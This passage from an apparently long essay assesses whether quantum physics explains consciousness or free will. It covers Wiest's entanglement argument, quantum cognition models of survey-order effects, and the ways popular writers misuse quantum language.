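Wiest replies to the charge about two mysteries by arguing that quantum physics has exactly the property that experience has and classical physics lacks. The physicist Christoph Simon gives a short version of the argument in *Can quantum physics help solve the hard problem of consciousness?* (2018), where he describes experience as "complex, yet unified". Wiest's longer version has these steps:

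1. A person's experience at any moment is a single whole with many parts. She sees a round red apple, not roundness and redness separately.
2. Conscious states affect behaviour as wholes. Otherwise, evolution could not have favoured them.
3. So the physical basis of an experience must be a whole with effects of its own.
4. Classical systems contain no such wholes, because local interactions between their parts fix everything they do.
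5. An entangled system is such a whole.
6. So the physical basis of experience is an entangled state.

The fifth step has good support from physics. Two spins can be in the entangled state

(|up⟩|down⟩ − |down⟩|up⟩)/√2

This is a complete description of the pair, yet it gives each spin on its own an equal chance of being found up or down along any direction. In classical physics, a complete description of a pair always includes a complete description of each member. Experiments on Bell's theorem also support the fifth step.

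The third and fourth steps are weaker. Wiest's example of a classical system is a tornado. The movements of air molecules determine everything that happens in it, so he regards "tornado" as a convenient name for a pattern with no effects as a whole. Tegmark had argued earlier that such patterns are real enough. A guitar string's vibration is spread along the whole string, and physicists can describe the string by its vibrations instead of the positions of its points. Wiest answers that the point-by-point description is always available, so the larger pattern is optional.

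But a pattern can have effects even if we can describe the same events without mentioning it. A tornado tears off roofs whichever description we use, and a pattern of firing across the brain could control speech even if each neuron responds only to its neighbours. The brain might unify the apple's colour and shape just by making both available together for memory, speech and action, which a classical network can do.

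Wiest could object that this explains why the brain uses colour and shape together, but not why a person experiences them together. The objection is fair, but physical unity doesn't explain that either without a further assumption. Wiest's is panprotopsychism, the view that the basic constituents of matter have properties that are not conscious themselves but can combine into consciousness. He links the physics to experience with the principle that the structure of entanglement in a collapsing state matches the unified contents of an experience.

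He thinks a classical theory could offer only an arbitrary list of conscious states. Integrated information theory, which Chalmers and McQueen borrowed for their model of collapse, is a counterexample. It gives a general rule for which systems are conscious, and the rule doesn't depend on quantum mechanics.

### Why aren't all entangled systems conscious?

Entanglement is common. In *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*, Gambini and Pullin (2024) defend a view similar to Wiest's and accept that the electrons in any atom with more than one are entangled. Decoherence also entangles a brain with the air and light around it. If entanglement is enough for a mind, every helium atom has one, and a person's mind extends well beyond her head.

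Some defenders accept part of this. According to *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025), simple quantum systems are "proto subjects", which merge into a single subject when they become entangled. *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world* (2023) gives a more exact rule, in which a system has a mind only if it has a pure quantum state that does not factorise. A pure state is a complete quantum state of the system's own, and it factorises if it is a product of separate states for the system's parts.

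*Quantum information in neural systems* (2021) explains why a pure state alone is not enough for a mind. Two brains that are not entangled with each other can have the joint pure state |brain A⟩|brain B⟩. If every pure state had a mind, the two brains would together have a third mind. The same paper argues that quantum coherence cannot bind experiences together, although popular accounts often use it to explain binding. A thousand particles can each be in a coherent superposition without any being entangled.

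The rule about pure states is a bridge principle, at least for the question of which systems have minds. But a real brain is entangled with the surrounding air, so it has no pure state of its own. The rule therefore has the strange consequence that the mind would belong to the brain, the air and everything else entangled with them.

Wiest instead replies that entanglement becomes conscious only through collapse. He argues that an entangled state has no physical effects as a whole until it collapses. Like Penrose and Hameroff, he treats the disorganised collapses outside living things as only proto-conscious. He also thinks a brain's irrelevant entanglements with its surroundings average out, because quantum amplitudes can cancel.

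The appeal to collapse does separate brains from helium atoms, but it makes collapse and organisation more important than entanglement, which brains and helium atoms both have. It also fits poorly with superconductivity, one of Wiest's own examples of an effect of quantum wholes, because in standard physics a superconductor carries current without its state having to collapse. The claim about averaging out has a more serious problem. The air and light around a brain carry away records of what it was doing, and these records prevent cancellation just as the path detectors did, so more contact with the surroundings produces more entanglement.

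Even if a brain had the right kind of entanglement, its quantum state might not have the same structure as experience. A visual field consists of colours and shapes arranged in space, and the quantum state of billions of proteins doesn't look much like that. Chalmers, whom Wiest quotes, considers this mismatch the biggest worry. Wiest suggests that calcium flowing into active neurons would make the state of their microtubules mirror what a person perceives.

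Gambini and Pullin point instead to how many properties entangled systems have. Describing 100 entangled two-state particles can take 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, or about 10³⁰. This would allow for many different qualities of experience, but it doesn't determine which state corresponds to seeing red. Ma and Wang call Wiest's principle an important step towards explaining the unity of experience, but conclude that it leaves the particular qualities largely unexplained.

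### Does quantum chance make room for free will?

The earliest reason for connecting quantum theory with consciousness was free will, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Approaches to Consciousness* (2004). Allori and Bricmont set out the argument that quantum mechanics seemed to defeat:

1. The past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.
2. People act freely only if they control their actions.
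3. If the past and the laws determine everything, nobody controls their actions.
4. So nobody acts freely.

If quantum events are truly random, the first premise is false. In pilot-wave theory it could still be true, because the randomness there reflects our ignorance. But refuting an argument against free will doesn't show that people have it. Allori and Bricmont imagine that the laws give a writer a 40% chance of typing one sentence and a 60% chance of typing another. Her future is open, but she has no more control over which sentence appears than if the laws had determined it in advance.

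Compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both be true, define a free action as one that a person's own desires and beliefs cause in the right way. On this view, randomness does not help explain free will, and it could weaken the connection between what people want and what they do.

The philosopher Robert Kane has given one of the best-known defenses of a role for chance in free choice. He considers people torn between two options, who have reasons for each and are trying to choose each. Chance may settle which effort succeeds, but either way they do something they were trying to do. This is a good answer to the objection that a random choice can't be a person's own. But it doesn't give people control over which effort succeeds, and two people with identical characters and reasons could still choose differently by luck.

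Other defenders suggest that the mind influences the probabilities of physical events. In 1992 the physicist Friedrich Beck and the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that a quantum process helps to trigger the release of neurotransmitter at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. A nerve impulse causes a release only some of the time, and they suggested that an intention briefly raises the probability. Stapp proposed in 2015 that the values in observers' minds bias the results of quantum events.

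These proposals give the mind some control by changing the Born rule, so they should have measurable effects. Suppose an intention raised the chance of release from 25% to 30%. Over 1,000 impulses, there would be about 300 releases instead of 250. Chance alone usually changes the number by only about 14. Beck and Eccles gave no further justification for assuming such an influence. They also had to explain how events at single synapses could add up to a decision, since mental activity goes with coordinated firing in thousands of neurons.

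Gambini and Pullin argue that quantum mechanics leaves room for experience to have effects because its laws fix only probabilities. A mind could then select individual results without breaking the Born rule, but only if its selections matched the rule's probabilities over many similar cases. If the rule gave people in a certain brain state a 40% chance of choosing cake, they would choose it 40% of the time however much they wanted it, and their choices would look statistically like chance.

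### Mind and matter as two aspects of one reality

Some thinkers use quantum theory as a model for the relation between mind and matter without proposing any quantum process in neurons, so calculations about decoherence in the brain don't count against their views. In dual-aspect views of this kind, mind and matter are two aspects of an underlying reality that is neither mental nor physical.

Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, developed such a view with the psychologist Carl Jung. They compared measurement in physics, which leads from an undivided, entangled reality to definite facts, with a process in Jung's psychology, in which conscious thoughts emerge from an unconscious that all people partly share. Pauli and Jung suggested that both transitions begin in the same neutral reality, where patterns called archetypes shape mind and matter together. Mental and physical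 events would then be correlated because they have a common source, without either causing the other.

They used this idea to interpret "synchronicity", Jung's term for coincidences that seem meaningful but have no ordinary causal connection. Bohm and the physicist Basil Hiley proposed a related view in which mind and matter both unfold from a hidden "implicate order".

A common source might explain why mental states correlate with brain states. But the theory would still have to specify how the neutral reality divides, and why one division comes with an experience of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes both views as speculations that go well beyond present quantum theory. It also reports that researchers have sorted more than 2,000 accounts of exceptional experiences into types based on Pauli and Jung's scheme. This classification suggests that the scheme is useful for describing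 such accounts, but it doesn't test whether meaningful coincidences happen more often than expected by chance. The comparison with entanglement is also loose, because nobody has written down a state for an archetype and calculated its correlations, as physicists can for entangled systems.

### Quantum probability without a quantum brain

Psychologists in a field called quantum cognition use quantum theory's rules for probability to model how people make judgements. Tresp, Li and colleagues stress in *Bayes or Heisenberg* (2025) that the field doesn't assume any quantum processes in the brain.

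One of its main subjects is how the order of questions in a survey affects the answers. Suppose a survey asks whether the mayor is honest and whether her deputy is. A quantum model represents a respondent's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the answer's direction. After the respondent answers, the arrow points in the direction of the answer given, much as a quantum state changes in a collapse.

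Suppose the arrow starts at 0°, with the "yes" direction for "the deputy is honest" at 30° and the one for "the mayor is honest" at 60°. Each "no" direction is at a right angle to its "yes". The chance of a yes to the first question is cos² 60°, or 25%, if it is about the mayor, and cos² 30°, or 75%, if it is about the deputy. The two yes directions are 30° apart, so someone who has just said yes to one question says yes to the other with probability 75%.

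| Result | Mayor first | Deputy first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 25% × 75% = 18.75% | 75% × 75% = 56.25% |
| Yes about the mayor | 25% | 62.5% |
| Yes about the deputy | 37.5% | 75% |
| Same answer to both | 75% | 75% |

Asking about the deputy first makes people much more likely to call the mayor honest. The last row illustrates the QQ equation, a prediction that the psychologist Zheng Wang and colleagues described in 2014. The share of people who give the same answer to both questions should not depend on the order of the questions, even though the individual answers do.

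The same numbers can model a well-known error in which people read about a woman called Linda and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the model, "bank teller" has a probability of 25% when people consider it directly, and "feminist" has a probability of 75%. If people think of "feminist" first, the probability of both is 56.25%, which is more than the 25% for "bank teller" considered directly.

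An ordinary computer can produce every number in the table without any arrows. It answers the first question yes with probability 25% or 75%, depending on the question, and then repeats that answer with probability 75%. Order matters because the first answer affects the second, which is also a natural explanation of order effects in people. On a larger scale, Tresp and colleagues replaced quantum states with ordinary probabilities, and then with a neural network, and the order effects remained.

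Interference did disappear from their probabilistic version, and quantum models use it to explain some other judgements. For example, some people would invest if they knew the economy would improve, and also if they knew it would decline, but refuse when they don't know which will happen. But a computer can calculate the interference with ordinary arithmetic, so the formula's success doesn't show what kind of physical process produces the judgement.

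The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes how classical neurons could produce such patterns. Each mental state corresponds to a large group of neural states. If the groups don't fit well with the way neural activity changes, mental states can appear incompatible, as position and momentum are in quantum mechanics. The entry calls this "quantum mind without quantum brain".

Wiest nevertheless cites quantum cognition as circumstantial evidence for a quantum brain. He concedes that classical networks might explain the findings but doubts that such explanations are plausible or general enough. His doubt is a reasonable challenge to people who build classical models, but surveys can't show whether neurons use superposition or entanglement.

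## When is a lay appeal to quantum mechanics a misuse of physics?

Psychologists who model survey answers with quantum probability use some of the mathematics without claiming anything about the physics of the brain. Popular writers more often use the vocabulary of quantum mechanics to make substantial claims. Some of what they write is accurate or at least fair speculation, but some has no support in physics.

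### How the appeal became popular

Physicists accused each other of mysticism long before popular books on the subject became bestsellers. *'Mysticism' in quantum mechanics* (Marin, 2009) traces the quarrel to the late 1920s. In 1928 Einstein called the views of Bohr and Heisenberg a "tranquilizing philosophy", or a religion. In a later letter he described Bohr as a mystic who forbade people to ask whether Schrödinger's cat was alive before anyone looked. Bohr repeatedly denied the charge. Heisenberg recalled Bohr insisting in 1927 that the observer could just as well be an animal or a piece of apparatus as a person.

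Other physicists were more open to the idea. Wolfgang Pauli hoped that physics and psychology would one day merge. The British astronomer Arthur Eddington told a large readership that "the stuff of the world is mind-stuff." Pascual Jordan, who had helped Heisenberg and Born develop the theory, wrote in 1932 that "we ourselves produce the results of measurements," when he was also speculating about parapsychology. By 1949, however, he thought that observation was a purely physical process. When British newspapers reported that Einstein believed the outer world derives from consciousness, he replied, "No physicist believes that."

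Marin probably overstates how much of the debate was about the mind. He reads Einstein's phrase "spooky action at a distance" as a protest against spirits, although Einstein's main complaint was about influences between distant places. But Marin's quotations show that New Age writers didn't invent the connection between quantum mechanics and mysticism.

In *The Tao of Physics* (1975), which reached a mass audience, Fritjof Capra compared modern physics with Hindu, Buddhist and Taoist thought. One of his main examples was the "bootstrap" theory, in which no particle is more basic than any other. He likened this to the Buddhist idea that everything contains everything else. Most physicists were already abandoning the bootstrap theory for one in which protons and neutrons consist of quarks.

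Capra also attended the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which began meeting in Berkeley in 1975 and is the subject of the historian David Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011). Jobs in physics were scarce, and the members had time to discuss Bell's theorem, which most of their colleagues ignored. Several hoped it would explain telepathy. One member, Nick Herbert, designed a device to send messages faster than light by copying photons. His design was precise enough for other physicists to find the mistake, and in doing so they proved in 1982 that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Because the Schrödinger equation is linear, a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly turns (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2 instead of two separate copies. The no-copying result now underlies quantum cryptography.

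Later bestsellers were rarely as precise. The physician Deepak Chopra published *Quantum Healing* in 1989. According to Times Higher Education, he argued in *Ageless Body, Timeless Mind* that illness and ageing are illusions because quantum mechanics has shown that "the physical world is a creation of the observer". The film *What the Bleep Do We Know!?* (2004) mixed a fictional story with interviews. David Albert, one of the philosophers in it, later complained that the film-makers had edited out his disagreement with them.

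*Teaching physics mysteries versus pseudoscience* (Kuttner and Rosenblum, 2006) uses the film to show how such accounts may begin with correct statements about quantum mechanics, move on to forgivable exaggeration and "then go off into complete hype". This is a good description, though Nauenberg thought that Kuttner and Rosenblum's own book, *Quantum Enigma*, went wrong in much the same way.

Mystical accounts of quantum physics are a minority, at least in the talks and newspaper articles that researchers have counted. In *Is everything quantum 'spooky and weird'?*, Meinsma, Kristensen and colleagues (2022) searched for mystical ideas in 501 talks about quantum science from TEDx, a programme of locally organised events whose recordings appear on YouTube. Often the idea was that quantum physics shows everything to be interconnected. Meinsma's doctoral thesis, *In a state of superposition*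 (2026), reports that 15% of the talks contained mystical ideas, although TEDx's guidelines discourage them. Among 385 Dutch newspaper articles, the share was 3%. Meinsma suggests that journalists try to stay within accepted science.

### Five ways to go wrong

A person misuses physics by presenting quantum mechanics as support for a claim that it doesn't support. This usually happens in one or more of five ways:

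- Switching the meaning of a word. A physicist's "observer" can be a detector, and a reader who takes it to mean a person will draw the wrong conclusion.
- Presenting a disputed interpretation as a result. "Every possible outcome happens" is what supporters of many worlds believe, and no experiment has shown it.
- Carrying an effect from small, isolated systems to large, warm ones without a mechanism. Electrons can be in superpositions of two places for long enough to interfere, but it doesn't follow that people can.
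- Inferring a link from a shared mystery. Two things can both be puzzling for unrelated reasons.
- Borrowing authority. The word "quantum", or a physicist's name, can make a claim sound scientific when nothing in the physics bears on it.

A metaphor is not a misuse, because it doesn't offer physics as evidence. Meinsma and colleagues left out talks that mentioned a "quantum leap" only in the sense of a big change. Being wrong about what the theory predicts, as Herbert was, is not a misuse either. A bad argument from physics can still have a true conclusion, but that conclusion needs a different argument to support it.

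### Eight common claims

The claim that "observation affects the system" is correct if "observation" means what physicists mean by it. For example, a detector that records a photon's path removes the interference. "Can affect" would be more accurate, because a photon already on the transmitted path stays there when a detector registers it. The claim becomes a misuse of physics only when the speaker later uses "observation" to mean "awareness".

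Many writers also say that particles have no definite properties until someone measures them. Bohr held something close to this about position and momentum, but in pilot-wave theory particles always have positions. The claim is therefore misleading unless it is qualified with "according to some interpretations". It is more misleading when people extend it to large objects. Einstein once asked his biographer Abraham Pais whether Pais really believed that the moon exists only when he looks at it. More than 10³⁴ photons of sunlight strike the moon every second, and each one that bounces off carries away some information about the moon's position. No experiment suggests that this position is indefinite until someone looks.

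Chopra misuses physics when he claims it has shown that the observer creates the physical world. He treats the observer as a mind, a view few physicists hold, and presents it as an established result. He also goes well beyond that view, since even Wigner never thought that a mind makes the photon or picks the result. A writer could accurately say that some distinguished physicists have given consciousness a role in measurement.

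The claim that "everything is connected" is partly true, since systems that interact generally become entangled. But entanglement can't carry a message or a feeling. Suppose two people each hold one of two particles whose spins are fully entangled. Whatever the first person does to her particle, the second will find his spin up half the time, so he can't tell from his own results whether she has done anything. A particle that is fully entangled with one partner also can't be entangled with any other. Entanglement is therefore not a good reason to believe in the unity of all things, though people may have good moral or religious reasons to believe in it.

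Self-help writers sometimes describe a person's future as a superposition of possibilities that she collapses by choosing. This is harmless as a metaphor, but taken literally it confuses superposition with having several options. Unlike a person's options, the parts of a superposition can cancel each other. In the two-path experiment, if the experimenter blocks one path, a quarter of the photons reach detector D1. If she opens it again, none do, even though there are now two routes to D1.

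The idea that quantum effects might play a part in consciousness is a legitimate hypothesis, though the evidence for it is weak. It becomes a misuse of physics when it is stated as fact. *Could quantum mechanics underlie conscious thought?*, the headline of a November 2026 article (Raymond, 2026), is a fair question, but the article's summary line is less careful in suggesting that there may be "more to our conscious brain processes than biology can explain". If robins navigate with entangled electrons, that is a fact of biology, and the same would be true of entangled states in neurons.

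Quantum healing, the idea that thought can cure the body directly through some quantum effect, is a more serious misuse of physics. Real medical uses of quantum physics rely on specific, measurable quantities. In a 3-tesla MRI scanner, for example, hydrogen nuclei respond to radio waves at about 128 million cycles per second, so engineers know exactly what frequency to transmit. *Obliterating Thingness* (2019) argues that any mechanism for quantum healing would have to fit into the framework that already explains MRI. Nobody has proposed one that does. Expectation and stress can change how ill a person feels, but they work through nerves and hormones, and "quantum" adds nothing to that explanation. A participant in *Hype in Science Communication* (2023), a study of scientists' views on publicity, also mentioned "quantum mattresses", where the word is used only for marketing.

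The claim that thoughts attract events, popular since the book and film *The Secret* (2006), has the least support. Its defenders use "energy" and "frequency" in senses that no physicist could measure, and they give no mechanism by which a wish could affect events. Laboratory tests of mental influence haven't produced reliable evidence for it either. Even if consciousness caused collapse, that wouldn't support the claim. *Quantum measurements are physical processes* (2012) points out that if consciousness had a role in measurement, it would only need to note the result. If wishing changed the odds of a result, the Born rule would be wrong, so nobody can consistently cite quantum mechanics as a reason to expect wishing to work.

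### Mystery as an explanation

People often argue that consciousness must be connected with quantum mechanics because science can't explain either. Chalmers mocked this argument, and history gives little reason to trust it. For example, in 1850 nobody knew what makes the sun shine or how children inherit their parents' features, and the explanations turned out to be nuclear fusion and DNA, which have little to do with each other.

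In "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions" (2007), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses vitalism, the old theory that a special force makes living flesh move. The theory described no mechanism and didn't help people predict anything new. But it felt like an answer, so it discouraged them from looking further. Yudkowsky argues that mystery is a fact about the person who is puzzled, not about the phenomenon, so one mystery can't explain another.

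The claim that consciousness is quantum often works like the appeal to a vital force. A reader can test it by asking what she should now expect to see that she didn't expect before. Penrose and Hameroff's theory passes this test because it gives a formula for the time of collapse and names the proteins involved, so it is more than a mysterious answer, even if it is probably wrong. Academics can fail the test too. Ma and Wang complain that much academic writing on quantum consciousness is "terminology-driven", meaning that it uses words such as "entanglement" without specifying what is entangled with what.

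Yudkowsky also criticizes people for projecting their own states of knowledge onto the world, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy. Someone who hasn't seen how a coin landed gives heads a probability of 1/2, but the coin is already either heads or tails. In the same way, a person can go from "nobody knows the result yet" to "there is no result yet", and then conclude that finding out brings the result about.

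Yudkowsky argues from the many-worlds interpretation, however, and this part of his case depends on it more than the other does. In his 2008 essays on quantum physics, he treats amplitudes as real features of the world. A QBist, who thinks that the quantum state records an agent's expectations, could accuse him of projecting a state of knowledge onto the world. Jaynes suspected that quantum physicists had confused states of knowledge with features of the world. So the fallacy is real, but physicists disagree about who commits it. For the popular argument, it shows only that the step from "unknown" to "indefinite" always needs an argument, which popular writers rarely give for large objects.

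*What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?* (Öz, August 2026) describes a more careful appeal to physics by the neuroscientist Christof Koch. Koch has become interested in idealism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of reality and not something the brain produces, partly because of an experience on a beach. He doesn't offer that experience as scientific evidence. According to Öz, he also doesn't argue that quantum physics explains consciousness. He mentions modern physics as a reminder that scientists have had to revise their deepest assumptions before. This isn't a misuse of physics, but it is weak support for idealism, because the history of physics is a reason to keep an open mind about present assumptions but doesn't favour any particular replacement.

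### How audiences understand quantum language

Such language may appeal to people partly because of how it sounds. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, tested how people respond to sentences that are grammatical but mean nothing. They took ten such sentences from websites that string buzzwords together at random, including one that used words from Chopra's Twitter posts. One sentence was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." In the first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated how profound each sentence was, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very"). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave the sentences an average rating above 3.

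A second study, with 187 American adults recruited online, added ten of Chopra's real posts. Participants rated these 2.77 on average, compared with 2.46 for the random sentences. People who rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too (the correlation was 0.88). But the researchers deliberately chose vague posts, so they aren't a fair sample of Chopra's writing.

In a third study, 114 people also rated ordinary motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and plain statements of fact. The average rating was 3.05 for the quotations, 2.72 for the meaningless sentences and vague posts, and 1.44 for the plain facts. People who did better on a reasoning test gave lower ratings to the meaningless material but not significantly lower ratings to the quotations, which suggests that they weren't simply harder to impress. The evidence is mixed, though, because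 in a fourth study better reasoners rated both the meaningless sentences and the quotations lower, and the gap between their two ratings was not significantly wider than other people's.

The correlations in this research are too small to show that believers in quantum mysticism are gullible, though critics sometimes cite it that way. In the first study, the correlation between the ratings and a test of reflective thinking was −0.33, so differences in reflection accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. Participants had also read that the sentences came from "relevant websites", and many may have assumed that somebody meant something by them. Most importantly, the sentences were meaningless, while most of the eight claims above have a meaning and some are false. A person can find a vague sentence profound without believing that a wish can change the odds of an event.

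For *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024), Majidy interviewed 12 instructors in Waterloo, Canada, who had together taught more than 100 quantum courses. They described students who believed that collapse requires a conscious observer, and they blamed popular media and textbook drawings of an eye beside the apparatus. One instructor sets quiz questions to reveal the belief. The instructors also said that students mistake a disputed view for part of the theory when teachers don't separate what experiments show from what an interpretation adds. The interviews don't show how common the belief is, since Majidy relied on teachers' memories and did not test students.

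Better knowledge of the experiments may not be enough to prevent such misuse. *Refined Characterization of Student Perspectives on Quantum Physics* (2011), which reports interviews with students, found no link between how well they understood the double-slit experiment and which interpretation of it they preferred. This is not very surprising, because the main interpretations predict the same pattern on the screen. Some students also thought of electrons differently in an atom than in the double-slit experiment.

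Meinsma gave 1,167 Dutch adults a news article with or without an explanation of superposition or entanglement. Those who read an explanation understood the physics better but felt that they had understood the article less well. A writer who leaves out the difficult part may therefore please readers more but teach them less. Metaphors did no better than plain explanations. Experts had rated a coin spinning in the air, heads and tails at once until it lands, as the most accurate metaphor for superposition. It conveys that the result is open, but unlike a superposition, a spinning coin can't produce interference.

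### In defence of laypeople

A layperson who thinks that quantum mechanics involves the mind can reply that eminent physicists said so first. Nauenberg writes that Einstein, Bohr, Heisenberg and Schrödinger all denied that consciousness has a role in physics, but Schrödinger's later work does not entirely fit that description. In the lectures that became *Mind and Matter*, which Marin quotes, he held that instruments never entirely replace the observer, because we learn nothing from a record until somebody reads it. He also wrote that physical theory "strongly suggests the indestructibility of Mind by Time". Beller makes a more general defence in *The Sokal Hoax*. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal had tricked a cultural studies journal into publishing a parody full of nonsense about physics. Beller argued that Bohr, Born, Heisenberg and Pauli deserve some of the blame for the kind of writing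 Sokal was mocking, because of their own philosophical pronouncements. *Quantum magic* (2011) says that psychics and astrologers have exploited the idea that consciousness causes collapse, but that scientists "have not been much better".

The layperson can also correctly point out that textbooks use "observer" loosely and that the experts still haven't agreed. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), the Copenhagen interpretation again came first, with 35.7%, and no other named interpretation got more than 11%. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) describes a 2011 poll of 33 specialists that also found no consensus.

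This is a good defence of the people who make these claims, and it should discourage physicists from sneering at them, but it is a much weaker defence of the claims themselves. Schrödinger's remark about unread records concerns knowledge. A photograph in a locked drawer informs nobody, but it still shows whatever the camera recorded. His step to an indestructible mind is philosophy and does not follow from any calculation in quantum mechanics. Even Pauli, perhaps the most mystical of the founders, gave no support to the idea that thoughts attract events. He wrote that the result of an observation lies outside the laws of nature but "cannot be influenced by the observer".

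Disagreement among physicists helps some lay claims more than others. Physicists disagree about whether a photon has a path, so a layperson who says it has none is taking a side in a live dispute. A few physicists still take seriously the idea that consciousness causes collapse, so a layperson can call it a possibility, though an unpopular one. But the main interpretations agree almost exactly on how often each result will occur, and none of them allows a person to change those frequencies by wishing, so disagreement over interpretations doesn't support the claim that a person can.

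How much blame a mistake deserves also depends on who makes it. A student who sees a drawing of an eye and concludes that measurement needs a mind deserves little blame, because the drawing is misleading. Someone who sells a treatment as "quantum" has a stronger duty to find out whether the word means anything, because customers may pay for the treatment or put off seeing a doctor.
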